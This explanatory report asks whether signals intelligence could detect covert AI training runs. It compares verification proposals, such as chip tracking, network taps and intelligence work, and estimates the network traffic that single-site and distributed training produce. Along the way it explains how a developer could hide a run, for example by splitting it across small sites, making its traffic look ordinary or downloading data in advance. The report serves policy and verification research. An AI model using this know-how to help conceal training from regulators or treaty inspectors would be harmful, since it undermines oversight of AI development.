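# Signals intelligence for detecting covert AI training

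## What signals intelligence is and what counts as covert AI training

Signals intelligence (SIGINT) is intelligence that states gain by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. Covert AI training means training a large AI model while hiding it from a rival state, a regulator, or a body that polices a treaty. Governments have intercepted communications for more than a century, but covert training is a newer concern. It is also partly hypothetical, because no treaty yet forbids anyone to train a model. Still, rival states already have reasons to hide what they are building, and some laws already impose duties on training above a certain size. Whether interception could expose a covert project depends on which signals from a training run an outsider can collect and how much those signals would prove.

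### The branches of signals intelligence

The US National Security Agency's (NSA) *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview* defines signals intelligence as intelligence derived from electronic signals and systems that foreign targets use, such as communications systems, radars and weapons systems. An archived NSA page divides it into three branches. Communications intelligence comes from messages and calls between people or machines. Electronic intelligence comes from signals that carry no message, such as those from radars and the sensors of weapon systems, according to the summary of US Air Force doctrine in Pangea Research's *What is SIGINT?*. Foreign instrumentation signals intelligence comes from the technical signals that equipment sends out during testing and use, such as the telemetry (readings of thrust, for instance) that a missile in flight transmits to its engineers.

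For AI, nearly everything of interest falls under communications intelligence, because a data centre has no radar to track and broadcasts no telemetry. Most of the communication is done by machines. Another NSA statement covers "communications or other data" that pass by radio, wire or other electromagnetic means, which is wide enough to include files sent between two computers over a cable.

A communication has content, which is what the parties say, and metadata, which is data about the communication, such as addresses, times and volumes. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from who communicates with whom, when and how much, without reading the content. For example, if a phone bill lists calls to a divorce lawyer, letting agents and a removals firm in the same week, a reader can guess that the caller is separating from a spouse and moving out. The guess may be wrong, because the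 caller could have been helping a sister, and an intelligence agency using traffic analysis can make the same kind of mistake. Traffic analysis matters for detecting covert AI training because encryption hides content but leaves much of the metadata visible. A network cannot deliver data without some address, and anyone watching the link can usually still see volume and timing.

Agencies can intercept communications in transit or collect data from the devices at either end. In bulk interception, an agency collects large volumes of communications and then selects what is relevant. With endpoint access, it obtains data from a computer or phone itself, where the data is not encrypted. Bulk interception can in principle reveal a project that nobody suspected, whereas endpoint access requires the agency to know which device to break into.

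Interception is one of a state's national technical means, the arms-control term for its own remote methods of checking on others, such as satellites, but usage of the term varies. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, stretch it to include whistleblowers and also list remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, but not interception. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include signals intelligence in national intelligence work, one of their six "layers" of verification, but rate its effectiveness as unclear.

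### How a developer trains a large model

A large language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion of them. Training is the search for parameter values that make the model good at predicting text. The developer puts copies of the model on thousands of chips (each copy is too big for one chip) and feeds each copy a different batch of text. For each batch, the chips compute the model's predictions, compare them with the real text, and calculate how every parameter should change to reduce the error. The chips then exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, average them, and apply the same update to every copy so that the copies stay identical. This cycle repeats with new batches for weeks or months, and the developer periodically saves the state of the model in case hardware fails.

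The exchange step is a large part of why developers build such big sites. Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that putting the chips in one place lets each reach the others over very fast links (400 gigabits per second and more in modern data centres) and makes it possible for staff to maintain all the hardware there. Internal traffic (which engineers call east-west traffic) is the data that chips exchange inside one data centre. Uplink traffic (north-south traffic) passes between the data centre and the outside world. In an ordinary run, chips exchange gradients over the internal network, so an interceptor outside the site sees only the uplink traffic.

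Distributed training means training one model on computers at several sites that exchange updates over a network. Newer methods let each site take many training steps alone before the sites average their results, which reduces the traffic between them but makes training somewhat less efficient. Distributed training is not suspicious in itself. Google works on it openly, and it offers a way around the limits on how much electricity a grid can supply to one place.

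The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations in it. One such operation is a FLOP. The standard estimate, which Rahman also uses, is

C = 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the correction. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which by this formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.

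FLOP measures the computation done, while H100-equivalents measure computing capacity. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and the unit lets analysts compare clusters built from different chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. On those assumptions, a month-long run takes about 1,000 H100s for 10²⁴ FLOP, 10,000 for 10²⁵ and 100,000 for 10²⁶. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. That much is hard to overlook, but 1,000 H100s would draw only about 1.3 MW at the same rate, which is easy to overlook. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, since the same run on a tenth of the hardware takes about ten times as long.

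### Three cases

A developer who wants to hide a run has broadly three options:

- **(a) A hidden data centre.** The developer trains at a site that outsiders do not know about, or do not recognise as a data centre.
- **(b) Forbidden training inside a known data centre.** Outsiders know the site, and the owner claims that it does only permitted work.
- **(c) One run spread over many small sites.** Each site is too small to attract notice or to fall under a registration rule.

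Work on verification already divides the problem this way. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorised data centres from unauthorised training runs. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months. They want verifiers to account for what known data centres do and to rule out hidden ones, and they group large decentralised collections of chips with the hidden sites.

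Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a similar split. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how they measure and watch at declared facilities but receive tips from national intelligence agencies about undeclared ones. An earlier version of the system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, although the weapon programmes behind them all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. The parallel is a decent guide to cases (a) and (b) but helps less with (c), because model updates, unlike nuclear material, don't have to travel physically between sites.

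An interceptor may have to show that a site exists, that it trains a model rather than serving one, how large the training run is, and who is responsible. Serving a model, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer its users.

In case (a), the main task is to establish that the site exists. Evidence can come from the people who build, supply and staff it, as well as from its computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests AI developers, data centres and chip producers as targets for signals intelligence. Finding the site does not show what it is used for, but a large secret data centre would itself violate some of the proposed agreements.

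In case (b) the existence of the site proves nothing, because the same chips can train a model one day and serve it the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would therefore begin chip monitoring by determining whether the chips are training or serving. An outsider who sees only uplink traffic would struggle to tell, so Baker and colleagues consider network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. In this setting, an inspector would usually install them with the operator's consent. Training and serving have also become harder to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the model generates many trial answers and the developer adjusts it based on their scores, so much of the computing resembles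 serving.

Case (c) also requires proof that the sites are part of the same training run. Each may look like any other small computer room, and Rahman doubts that a regulator who had found one could always show that it was part of a larger run. The developer need not own the sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes an actor who divides a run among several cloud companies, and argues that detection will be difficult unless those companies share information. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that internet providers look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but concedes that competent adversaries might defeat such a search. As an alternative, it suggests that intelligence agencies target these operations directly.

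The size of a training run is hard to estimate in all three cases. The rules depend on total FLOP, which an analyst without the developer's records has to calculate from the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the length of the run. A cluster's capacity gives only an upper limit, because the owner may have divided it among dozens of unrelated jobs. Responsibility can be just as hard to establish. A regulator needs the name of the developer, and a treaty body would need to link the run to a state, but the company that owns a building may rent the chips to another company, which may be working for a government.

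The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent sites or runs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a low rate is a problem when most sites are innocent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. If all of them were innocent, a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate would still flag about ten.

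### Who would want to know, and under which rules

Between rival states, no rule forbids the training, so "covert" means only that the state doing it would rather not disclose it. An intelligence agency wants to know what the other state will be able to do and when. Even companies that publish a lot control much of what outsiders learn about their training runs. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that on 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disclosed a delay in training. A foreign government that wanted to check this claim would have had little evidence besides the company's statement and the government's own sources.

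Several regulations use FLOP thresholds. The table draws on Rahman's survey of them and adds the draft treaty for comparison.

| Rule | Threshold | What applies above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting; penalties of up to $1 million | In force |
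| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | Report to the federal government | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| The same draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition | Proposal |

Neither of the two laws in force bans training runs, whatever their size. A developer who hides a run from a European or Californian regulator is avoiding duties, which is a weaker motive than avoiding a ban, and the regulator has more ordinary ways than interception to find out. The NSA could not simply help California check on a Californian company, because its mission covers foreign powers, organisations and persons, and international terrorists. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, which would put both above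 the European threshold and below the Californian one. The draft treaty would prohibit much smaller runs, including the one that trained DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A treaty body with such powers remains hypothetical. In early December 2026 no international agreement limited the training of AI models, and that autumn's diplomacy had not come close to producing one. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence". The dialogue covers safety, risk management, model testing and human oversight, according to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*. It has no mechanism for verification or enforcement, and for that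 reason War on the Rocks, in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, declines to call it arms control.

In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same report quotes Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". Even autonomous weapons, which diplomats have discussed for over a decade, have no binding rules. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years on a possible accord, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

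Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He asks instead for US legislation to slow the pace and for coordination with China on safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks domestic measures will not be enough. He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, before the two governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

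## The main views on whether interception can find hidden training

Any government that joined an international slowdown would want a way to catch cheats, but few published proposals suggest interception. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing international agreements on advanced AI. Some are complete agreements, and others deal only with verification, which means checking that the parties keep the rules. The table shows how many of the eight list each method of finding undeclared AI data centres.

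| Means of finding hidden sites | Proposals that list it (out of eight) |
|---|---|
| Satellites | 6 |
| Aircraft and drones | 5 |
| Monitoring of power consumption | 5 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 |
| Human intelligence and interviews | 4 |
| Cyber or signals intelligence | 2 |
| Monitoring where AI researchers work | 2 |
| Seismic, acoustic and similar sensors | 1 |

By contrast, seven of the eight would keep a register of where AI chips are.

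The count is a rough guide. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not list signals intelligence, but it would have intelligence agencies help locate the world's existing AI chips, and those agencies would presumably intercept communications in the process. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is one of the two that do list it, but its entry on the subject is two sentences long. The eight are also not fully independent of one another, because Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) co-wrote three of them.

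People who have written about the problem hold roughly four views. The views overlap, and several authors support more than one.

### Intelligence as an independent layer

Baker and colleagues want states to check on large-scale AI work through six largely independent layers. They think each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to get past all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness, according to Baker and colleagues |
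|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; states may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices check the data that chips exchange against the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much computing took place, and the declared work has to add up to it | Unsolved technical problems; analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
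| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Verifiers question staff and look for inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and signals intelligence | More adversarial, hard for third parties to check, and of unclear effectiveness |

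Signals intelligence belongs to the last layer, and the argument for that layer starts from the size of the workforce. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres or worked for suppliers. A secret project of similar size would need hundreds of people to keep quiet, both in person and on their phones and computers.

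Concealment tends to increase the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state building a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state would probably have to hire one of them, and an intelligence agency could look for sources inside those companies. An underground site would avoid that problem, but it would still cost more and involve more people than an ordinary building. A state that tries to defeat the technical layers might also need more people, such as engineers to find a flaw in a chip, tamper with it, or slip an altered design into a factory. One interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about any change to an existing chip's design, because the change needs several approvals and the finished chips are tested.

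Intelligence agencies also don't need the suspect's permission. A state can refuse inspectors and taps, and it can stop its employees from meeting verifiers, but it cannot opt out of foreign espionage. The agencies already exist, whereas much of the chip and sensor technology does not. States with weak agencies might be able to rely on stronger ones. If the United States and China both joined an agreement, a third country might trust each of them to watch the other, since both would have an interest in doing so. Baker and colleagues would leave this work to national agencies. An international body with a licence to spy would expose its members to new risks, while national espionage is a risk they already face.

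MIRI's Technical Governance Team reaches a similar conclusion about large secret projects, but its argument rests on how few people could lead one rather than, as for Baker and colleagues, on how many could leak. The team puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000 and guesses that a few hundred of them matter most. If that is right, governments could keep track of most of the people a secret project would want to recruit. The team expects some chips to escape monitoring (its author guesses between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents) but hopes these would be too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence. The argument assumes that an agreement is already in force, with supplier audits, inspections and auditors inside AI companies, so it concerns what a whole monitoring system could catch. Interception would be a small part of that system at most.

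Supporters of this view acknowledge that a violator might confine the work to a small group that it vets and watches closely. AI systems that do more of the engineering could also shrink the workforce, although Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as project leaders and the staff who build and repair data centres. There is little public evidence about how well the intelligence layer would perform. Baker and colleagues list selected open research problems for the three hardware layers but none for the other three, partly because their research was unclassified.

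### Follow the chips

Others think that anyone who watches networks for signs of training starts at a disadvantage, and that governments should track chips instead. A person could accept either claim without the other.

Rahman does not recommend having internet providers monitor traffic, which he rates as "very low" in effectiveness against both states and non-state groups. Encryption leaves providers with little more than volume and routing to analyse, so he thinks evaders have the advantage, though he says more research is needed to establish whether any such method is feasible. He rates a chip register that also verifies location as much more effective, with a high rating against non-state groups and a medium one against states. Koopmanschap and Barten are similarly pessimistic about traffic, though they do not analyse it in detail. They consider uplink traffic at best a weak signal, which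 a careful operator could suppress.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues for focusing on chips, on the premise that outsiders cannot reliably find the data centres that matter. With distributed training, each site could be modest. A site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

The paper also argues that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. Most data centres do work other than AI. By one estimate from 2024, AI accounted for less than a fifth of the power that data centres consumed, although that share has probably grown since. A rule covering every medium-sized data centre would apply to many sites with no AI chips, including some that run governments' classified networks. Once inside, inspectors would still look for AI chips.

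Finally, few companies can make the chips. The paper counts fewer than 20 factories that do so. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need and that only one, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A verifier who watched these places could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.

Existing chips are harder to account for because nobody tracked them centrally when they were sold. In the simplest version of the scheme, countries would declare where their AI chips are, inspectors would check a random sample in person, and cameras would confirm that the chips stayed in place. In a more advanced version, servers at known locations would send each chip a message and time its reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. This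 works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip, and secure versions are at least two years away, according to the paper.

Public sources already account for much of the world's stock of advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. That doesn't show which building each chip is in, and it leaves hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions of chips with no known owner. But if every new chip went straight into a monitored site, the search for hidden sites would only have to cover chips made before the agreement began.

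People who hold this view still see a use for intelligence work. Rahman counts traditional intelligence among the most effective countermeasures, alongside chip tracking and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends using national intelligence to look for undeclared data centres, but does not expect that search to be the main means of verification. Both works reject a plan that depends on spotting a secret site or a suspicious pattern of traffic from outside.

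### Sensors inside the data centre

A register shows where the chips are but not what they are doing. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that outsiders cannot reliably find this out. Satellites and spies can reveal a state's broad activities, such as its investments in computing and power supply, but are of limited use for learning which computations it runs. The state therefore has to help prove its compliance by letting verification hardware into its data centres.

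Harack and colleagues test their proposals against four pessimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres matter as well as large ones. The second is that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a developer can do with a given amount of computing. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to govern even this work in detail. A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions. The assumptions make outside espionage look weaker, since it would have to find small sites and then distinguish permitted secret work from forbidden secret work.

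Harack and colleagues propose that states install narrow-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse sensitive records without exposing them. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They cite a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways to verify missiles widened the range of realistic agreements and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

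The network taps and analog sensors in Baker and colleagues' scheme are based on the same reasoning. States could fit some versions to chips already in use, and both sides could vet the devices before installation. The evidence would also be easier to share than national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues say third parties struggle to verify. Two rivals who had vetted the same meter would have less room to dispute its readings. However, the technology is unfinished, and precise checks might require a device for every chip, or millions in total.

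This approach needs an agreement, so it doesn't help a state that wants to know what a rival is training now. It also covers only sites that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if verifiers cannot find hidden facilities, they will monitor only the computing its owners choose to show.

### The costs of watching

The fourth view is that monitoring could do more harm than the detection is worth. The arguments below come from people who support verification and think its harms should be weighed or reduced. Their arguments are about monitoring AI in general, but most would also apply to interception.

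The balance between burden and effectiveness looks worst for monitoring internet traffic. Rahman rates its effectiveness as very low and its burden on people uninvolved in illicit training as "medium". A provider cannot search its customers' traffic for a pattern without examining the traffic of people who have done nothing wrong. This objection applies to bulk interception for any purpose.

Monitoring threatens privacy more as it expands. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring could infringe privacy rights if it had to cover consumer hardware, and create security risks if it had to cover military data centres. The paper describes tracking individual experts as promising but says it raises concerns about privacy and sovereignty. Several governments could end up following the career of an engineer who had never worked on a secret project.

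Whoever runs the system also gains power from it. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation, and concentrate information and power in a few hands. Better lie detectors might make interviews far more useful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research into them because governments could abuse them. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current course carries more.

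States have their own version of the privacy objection. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state that reveals enough to prove its compliance may believe it has made itself less safe. They call this the central political challenge for some agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their comparison, but note that these may stop a scheme before any technical limit does.

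A mistaken finding could also start a war. The MIRI team expects leaders who fear extinction to threaten to destroy other countries' AI infrastructure unless those countries accept monitoring, and to treat an attack as a credible last resort. Interception would be an awkward basis for such a threat or attack, because the accusing state may refuse to show its evidence, and the accused state could not then rebut it.

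Supporters of monitoring reply that the alternative is worse. Scher and colleagues believe that a race to superintelligence poses greater risks than their treaty does, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that the danger from AI is likely to outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. The strength of this argument depends largely on how dangerous hidden training would be. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at one in ten might accept intrusions that someone who puts it at one in a million would find absurd.

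### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to eight points:

1. Rahman doubts that outsiders can recognise training from the traffic that leaves a site, while *The Closing Window* would still have internet providers look for suspicious patterns.
2. Optimists think that metadata can reveal a good deal, and pessimists think that a careful operator can make it look ordinary.
3. Baker and colleagues expect a large workforce to be hard to silence, but a project with a small, closely watched team might give much less away.
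4. Open research cannot settle whether intelligence agencies already know far more about foreign training than outsiders do.
5. Harack and colleagues think that rival states could come to accept verification devices in their data centres, whereas a state that puts secrecy first may never let them in.
6. The MIRI team hopes that too few chips would escape monitoring to matter, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as violations need less computing.
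7. Some would let weaker states rely on the intelligence of stronger ones, and others would want evidence that they could check for themselves.
8. Supporters of strict monitoring think that the danger from AI justifies the intrusion, and people who fear the watchers more than the training do not.

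## How much traffic a training run sends outside its own buildings

Whether outsiders can recognise training from the traffic leaving a site depends first on how much traffic there is. Training a large language model at a single site sends out very little, and the uplink may carry no more data than twenty people would use watching high-definition video. Splitting the run between sites adds traffic, and the amount depends mostly on the model's size and how often the sites exchange updates.

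Engineers measure network speeds in bits per second and file sizes in bytes. A byte is eight bits. A megabit (Mb) is a million bits, and a gigabit (Gb), a terabit (Tb) and a petabit (Pb) are each a thousand times the unit before. Streaming high-definition video takes roughly 5 Mb/s.

### A run in one data centre

Llama 3.1-405B is a good worked example because Meta published both its size and how much computation it took to train. Developers have trained larger models since that 2024 run, but the same steps apply to them.

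The training text, about 15.6 trillion tokens, is the first thing to move. Each token is stored as a number that gives its place in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can number only 65,536 entries, too few for most current vocabularies, so four bytes per token is a reasonable assumption. The whole text then takes up 62.4 terabytes (TB).

To turn that into a rate, we need the length of the run. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives the size of the cluster as 16,000 H100s. With the earlier assumptions of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% of that achieved, the run takes

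3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 5.9 million seconds, or 69 days.

Spread evenly over 69 days, the text needs about 84 Mb/s. The 40% figure is the least certain of these inputs. At 50%, the run would take 55 days and the text would need 105 Mb/s, so 100 Mb/s is a reasonable round number. The developer could also download all the text before the run starts, which would take about 14 hours on a 10 Gb/s link, and then no training text would have to cross the uplink during the run.

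The updates that chips exchange are far larger. If each of the 16,000 chips has one 400 Gb/s link, the internal network has a capacity of 6.4 Pb/s, about 75 million times the flow of training text. Chips don't fill their links all the time, so a more careful comparison starts from the gradients. At two bytes per parameter, a full set for this model is 810 gigabytes (GB). If a training step takes ten seconds (an assumed figure), each copy of the model has to send about 650 Gb/s of gradients, nearly 8,000 times the flow of text. Chips that share a copy also exchange intermediate results, which adds to the traffic. The gap is wide because each token enters once, as four bytes, while every step produces a correction for each of the 405 billion parameters.

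The developer also saves copies of the model so that training can resume after a failure. Each copy contains the parameters and usually two running averages for each parameter, which the training method uses to set the size of the next change. At four bytes per number, a copy takes up 4.9 TB. These copies are most useful close to the chips, so they would normally stay on the site. If the developer also sent one a day to another building as a backup, the uplink would carry an average of 450 Mb/s, more than five times the flow of text.

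Monitoring data produces less traffic. If every chip reported 50 four-byte readings a second, the total would be about 26 Mb/s, and staff watching from elsewhere would probably look at summaries, which need much less bandwidth.

When training ends, the run may send out its finished weights, which are the final values of the model's parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 810 GB, and sending them would take about 11 minutes at 10 Gb/s or 18 hours at 100 Mb/s. They don't need to leave the site if it will also serve the model.

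The traffic most typical of training never leaves the building. An observer of the uplink might see a bulk download before the run, a modest inward flow during it, and one or more large files going out. A film studio backing up its footage could easily generate more traffic than that. The site would draw around 20 MW, a lot of electricity for so little traffic, but a bitcoin mine also uses a lot of power and little bandwidth.

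Serving the model would not stand out by volume either. A site that exchanged a million tokens a second with its users would need only 32 Mb/s for the tokens themselves, although it would connect to many users and a training site might connect to few. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors limit the bandwidth into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could then exchange the tokens needed to serve a model, but not the much larger flow of gradients needed to join a large training run.

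### Training that draws on the outside world

Some kinds of training do create substantial outside traffic. The volumes in this part are illustrations from assumed figures, not measurements.

Collecting text from the web takes more bandwidth than moving the finished collection, because a web page is mostly code, images and menus. If a developer kept one byte in twenty of what it downloaded, gathering Llama's training text over the same 69 days would need about 1.7 Gb/s. An observer would see connections to very many websites, with nearly all the data flowing in. A crawl is weak evidence that a training run is under way, because search engines and web archives produce the same pattern, and a developer can finish crawling months before training begins and do it from another building.

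Video takes up even more space. A million hours at 5 Mb/s comes to 2.25 petabytes (a petabyte, or PB, is 1,000 TB), and moving that over 69 days would need 3 Gb/s. Models that work with both images and text are now common. The 2026 Google DeepMind experiments described below, for example, trained models on a mixture of the two. But still images take up much less space than video, and a developer can download any of this material in advance, just like text.

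Reinforcement learning is an exception, because some of its traffic has to flow during training. If the model has to use a tool such as a web browser for its trial answers, each attempt may contact machines outside the site. If 10,000 attempts were under way at once and each opened a 2 MB page every minute, the site would take in about 2.7 Gb/s. If the tools and practice environments run on the developer's own machines in the same building, this traffic stays inside the building.

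A developer can also generate the trial answers at one site and compute the updates at another. The answers are small because they are only text, but the site that generates them needs the latest version of the model. Sending 810 GB once an hour would average 1.8 Gb/s. An observer would see transfers of the same size at regular intervals in one direction and a much smaller flow in the other. That is still far less traffic than exchanging gradients at every step. Rahman treats pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, as the part of development that needs the most communication, and reinforcement learning as easier to spread over several sites.

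### Sites that exchange updates less often

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* divides multi-site training into large companies linking their own clusters and communities training a model together over the internet. Communities cannot simply copy the methods used inside a data centre, because their connections are too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical consumer's upload speed at around 60 Mb/s. At that speed, sending one set of gradients for Llama 3.1-405B would take 30 hours, and a run needs a new set at every step.

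The way round this is to exchange updates less often. The idea goes back at least to a 2019 method called local SGD, and in 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues adapted it to language models as DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
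3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones, which gives its total change since the last exchange.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the result to the old parameters, and start again from the new common copy.

In symbols, with M sites, θ for the common parameters at the start of the round and θₘ for those of site m at the end, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

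DiLoCo treats Δ as if it were a gradient and adds momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' movement into the current one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that this gives a much better model than simply subtracting Δ from θ, which would leave the sites with the average of all the copies.

The traffic is easy to calculate. If N is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes for each and r the factor by which the site compresses its changes, then one site sends

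V = N × b ÷ r

bytes in each exchange. With T seconds from one exchange to the next, its average upload is 8V ÷ T bits per second.

### Covenant-72B

We can fill in the formula with figures from a run in early 2026. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over the internet. Anyone could join, and a blockchain-based scheme scored contributions and rewarded participants for them.

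Each participant trained for 30 steps and then compressed its changes to the model. The software divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 values and sent only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each one's rough value and 12 bits for its position. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits (4,096 values of 32 bits) to 896, a factor of 146. The participant saved what it left out and added most of it to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent corrections would eventually be sent.

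With N = 72.7 billion, b = 4 and r = 146, each participant uploaded about 2 GB per exchange. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so T is 1,270 seconds. The upload rate therefore averaged about 12.5 Mb/s, slightly more than two video streams use.

Downloads were larger, because each participant collected everyone else's changes and did the averaging itself. With 20 contributors, that is 19 files or about 38 GB per round, an average of roughly 240 Mb/s.

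These volumes are too large for the reported 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads. At those speeds, 2 GB would take nearly two and a half minutes to send and 38 GB about ten minutes to receive. Participants may have had faster connections than the limits suggest, some of the transfer may have happened outside the 70 seconds, or the files may have been smaller than the formula implies. Both volumes are estimates, but the upload figure is probably more reliable because it follows directly from the compression settings.

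Either way, exchanging uncompressed changes after every step of about 40 seconds would have needed more than 4,000 times as much bandwidth, about 58 Gb/s per participant. Even with so much less communication, the model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B, although it scored somewhat lower than LLaMA-2 on several other tests. LLaMA-2 was trained on almost twice as much text, but it was an old model by 2026, so the comparison shows that the method works, not that it can match the best models.

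The run was also small by current standards. The usual formula gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about an eightieth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have required approval and monitoring for a run of this size but would not have prohibited it. Epoch AI found that training over the internet was growing about twentyfold a year and judged it technically feasible at the largest scale, but thought decentralised developers were unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade.

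Each participant uploaded its changes as a file to online storage run by the company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded it from there. Someone watching one participant's connection would have seen about 2 GB go to the storage provider and up to 38 GB come back every 21 minutes or so. The participant also had to download training text, but only about 47 MB per round, which is tiny compared with the updates. In a single data centre, by contrast, the training text may be the main thing that crosses the uplink.

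The storage provider had a much better view. With 20 contributors, roughly 40 GB would arrive from 20 places at about the same time, and about 750 GB would leave for the same places shortly afterwards. This would repeat for 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about three months. The actual number of contributors varied, with an average of 24.4 participants submitting changes in each round and the system using the changes from 16.9 of them. Nobody needed to intercept traffic to learn any of this, because the organisers ran the project in the open and participants could see where the files were.

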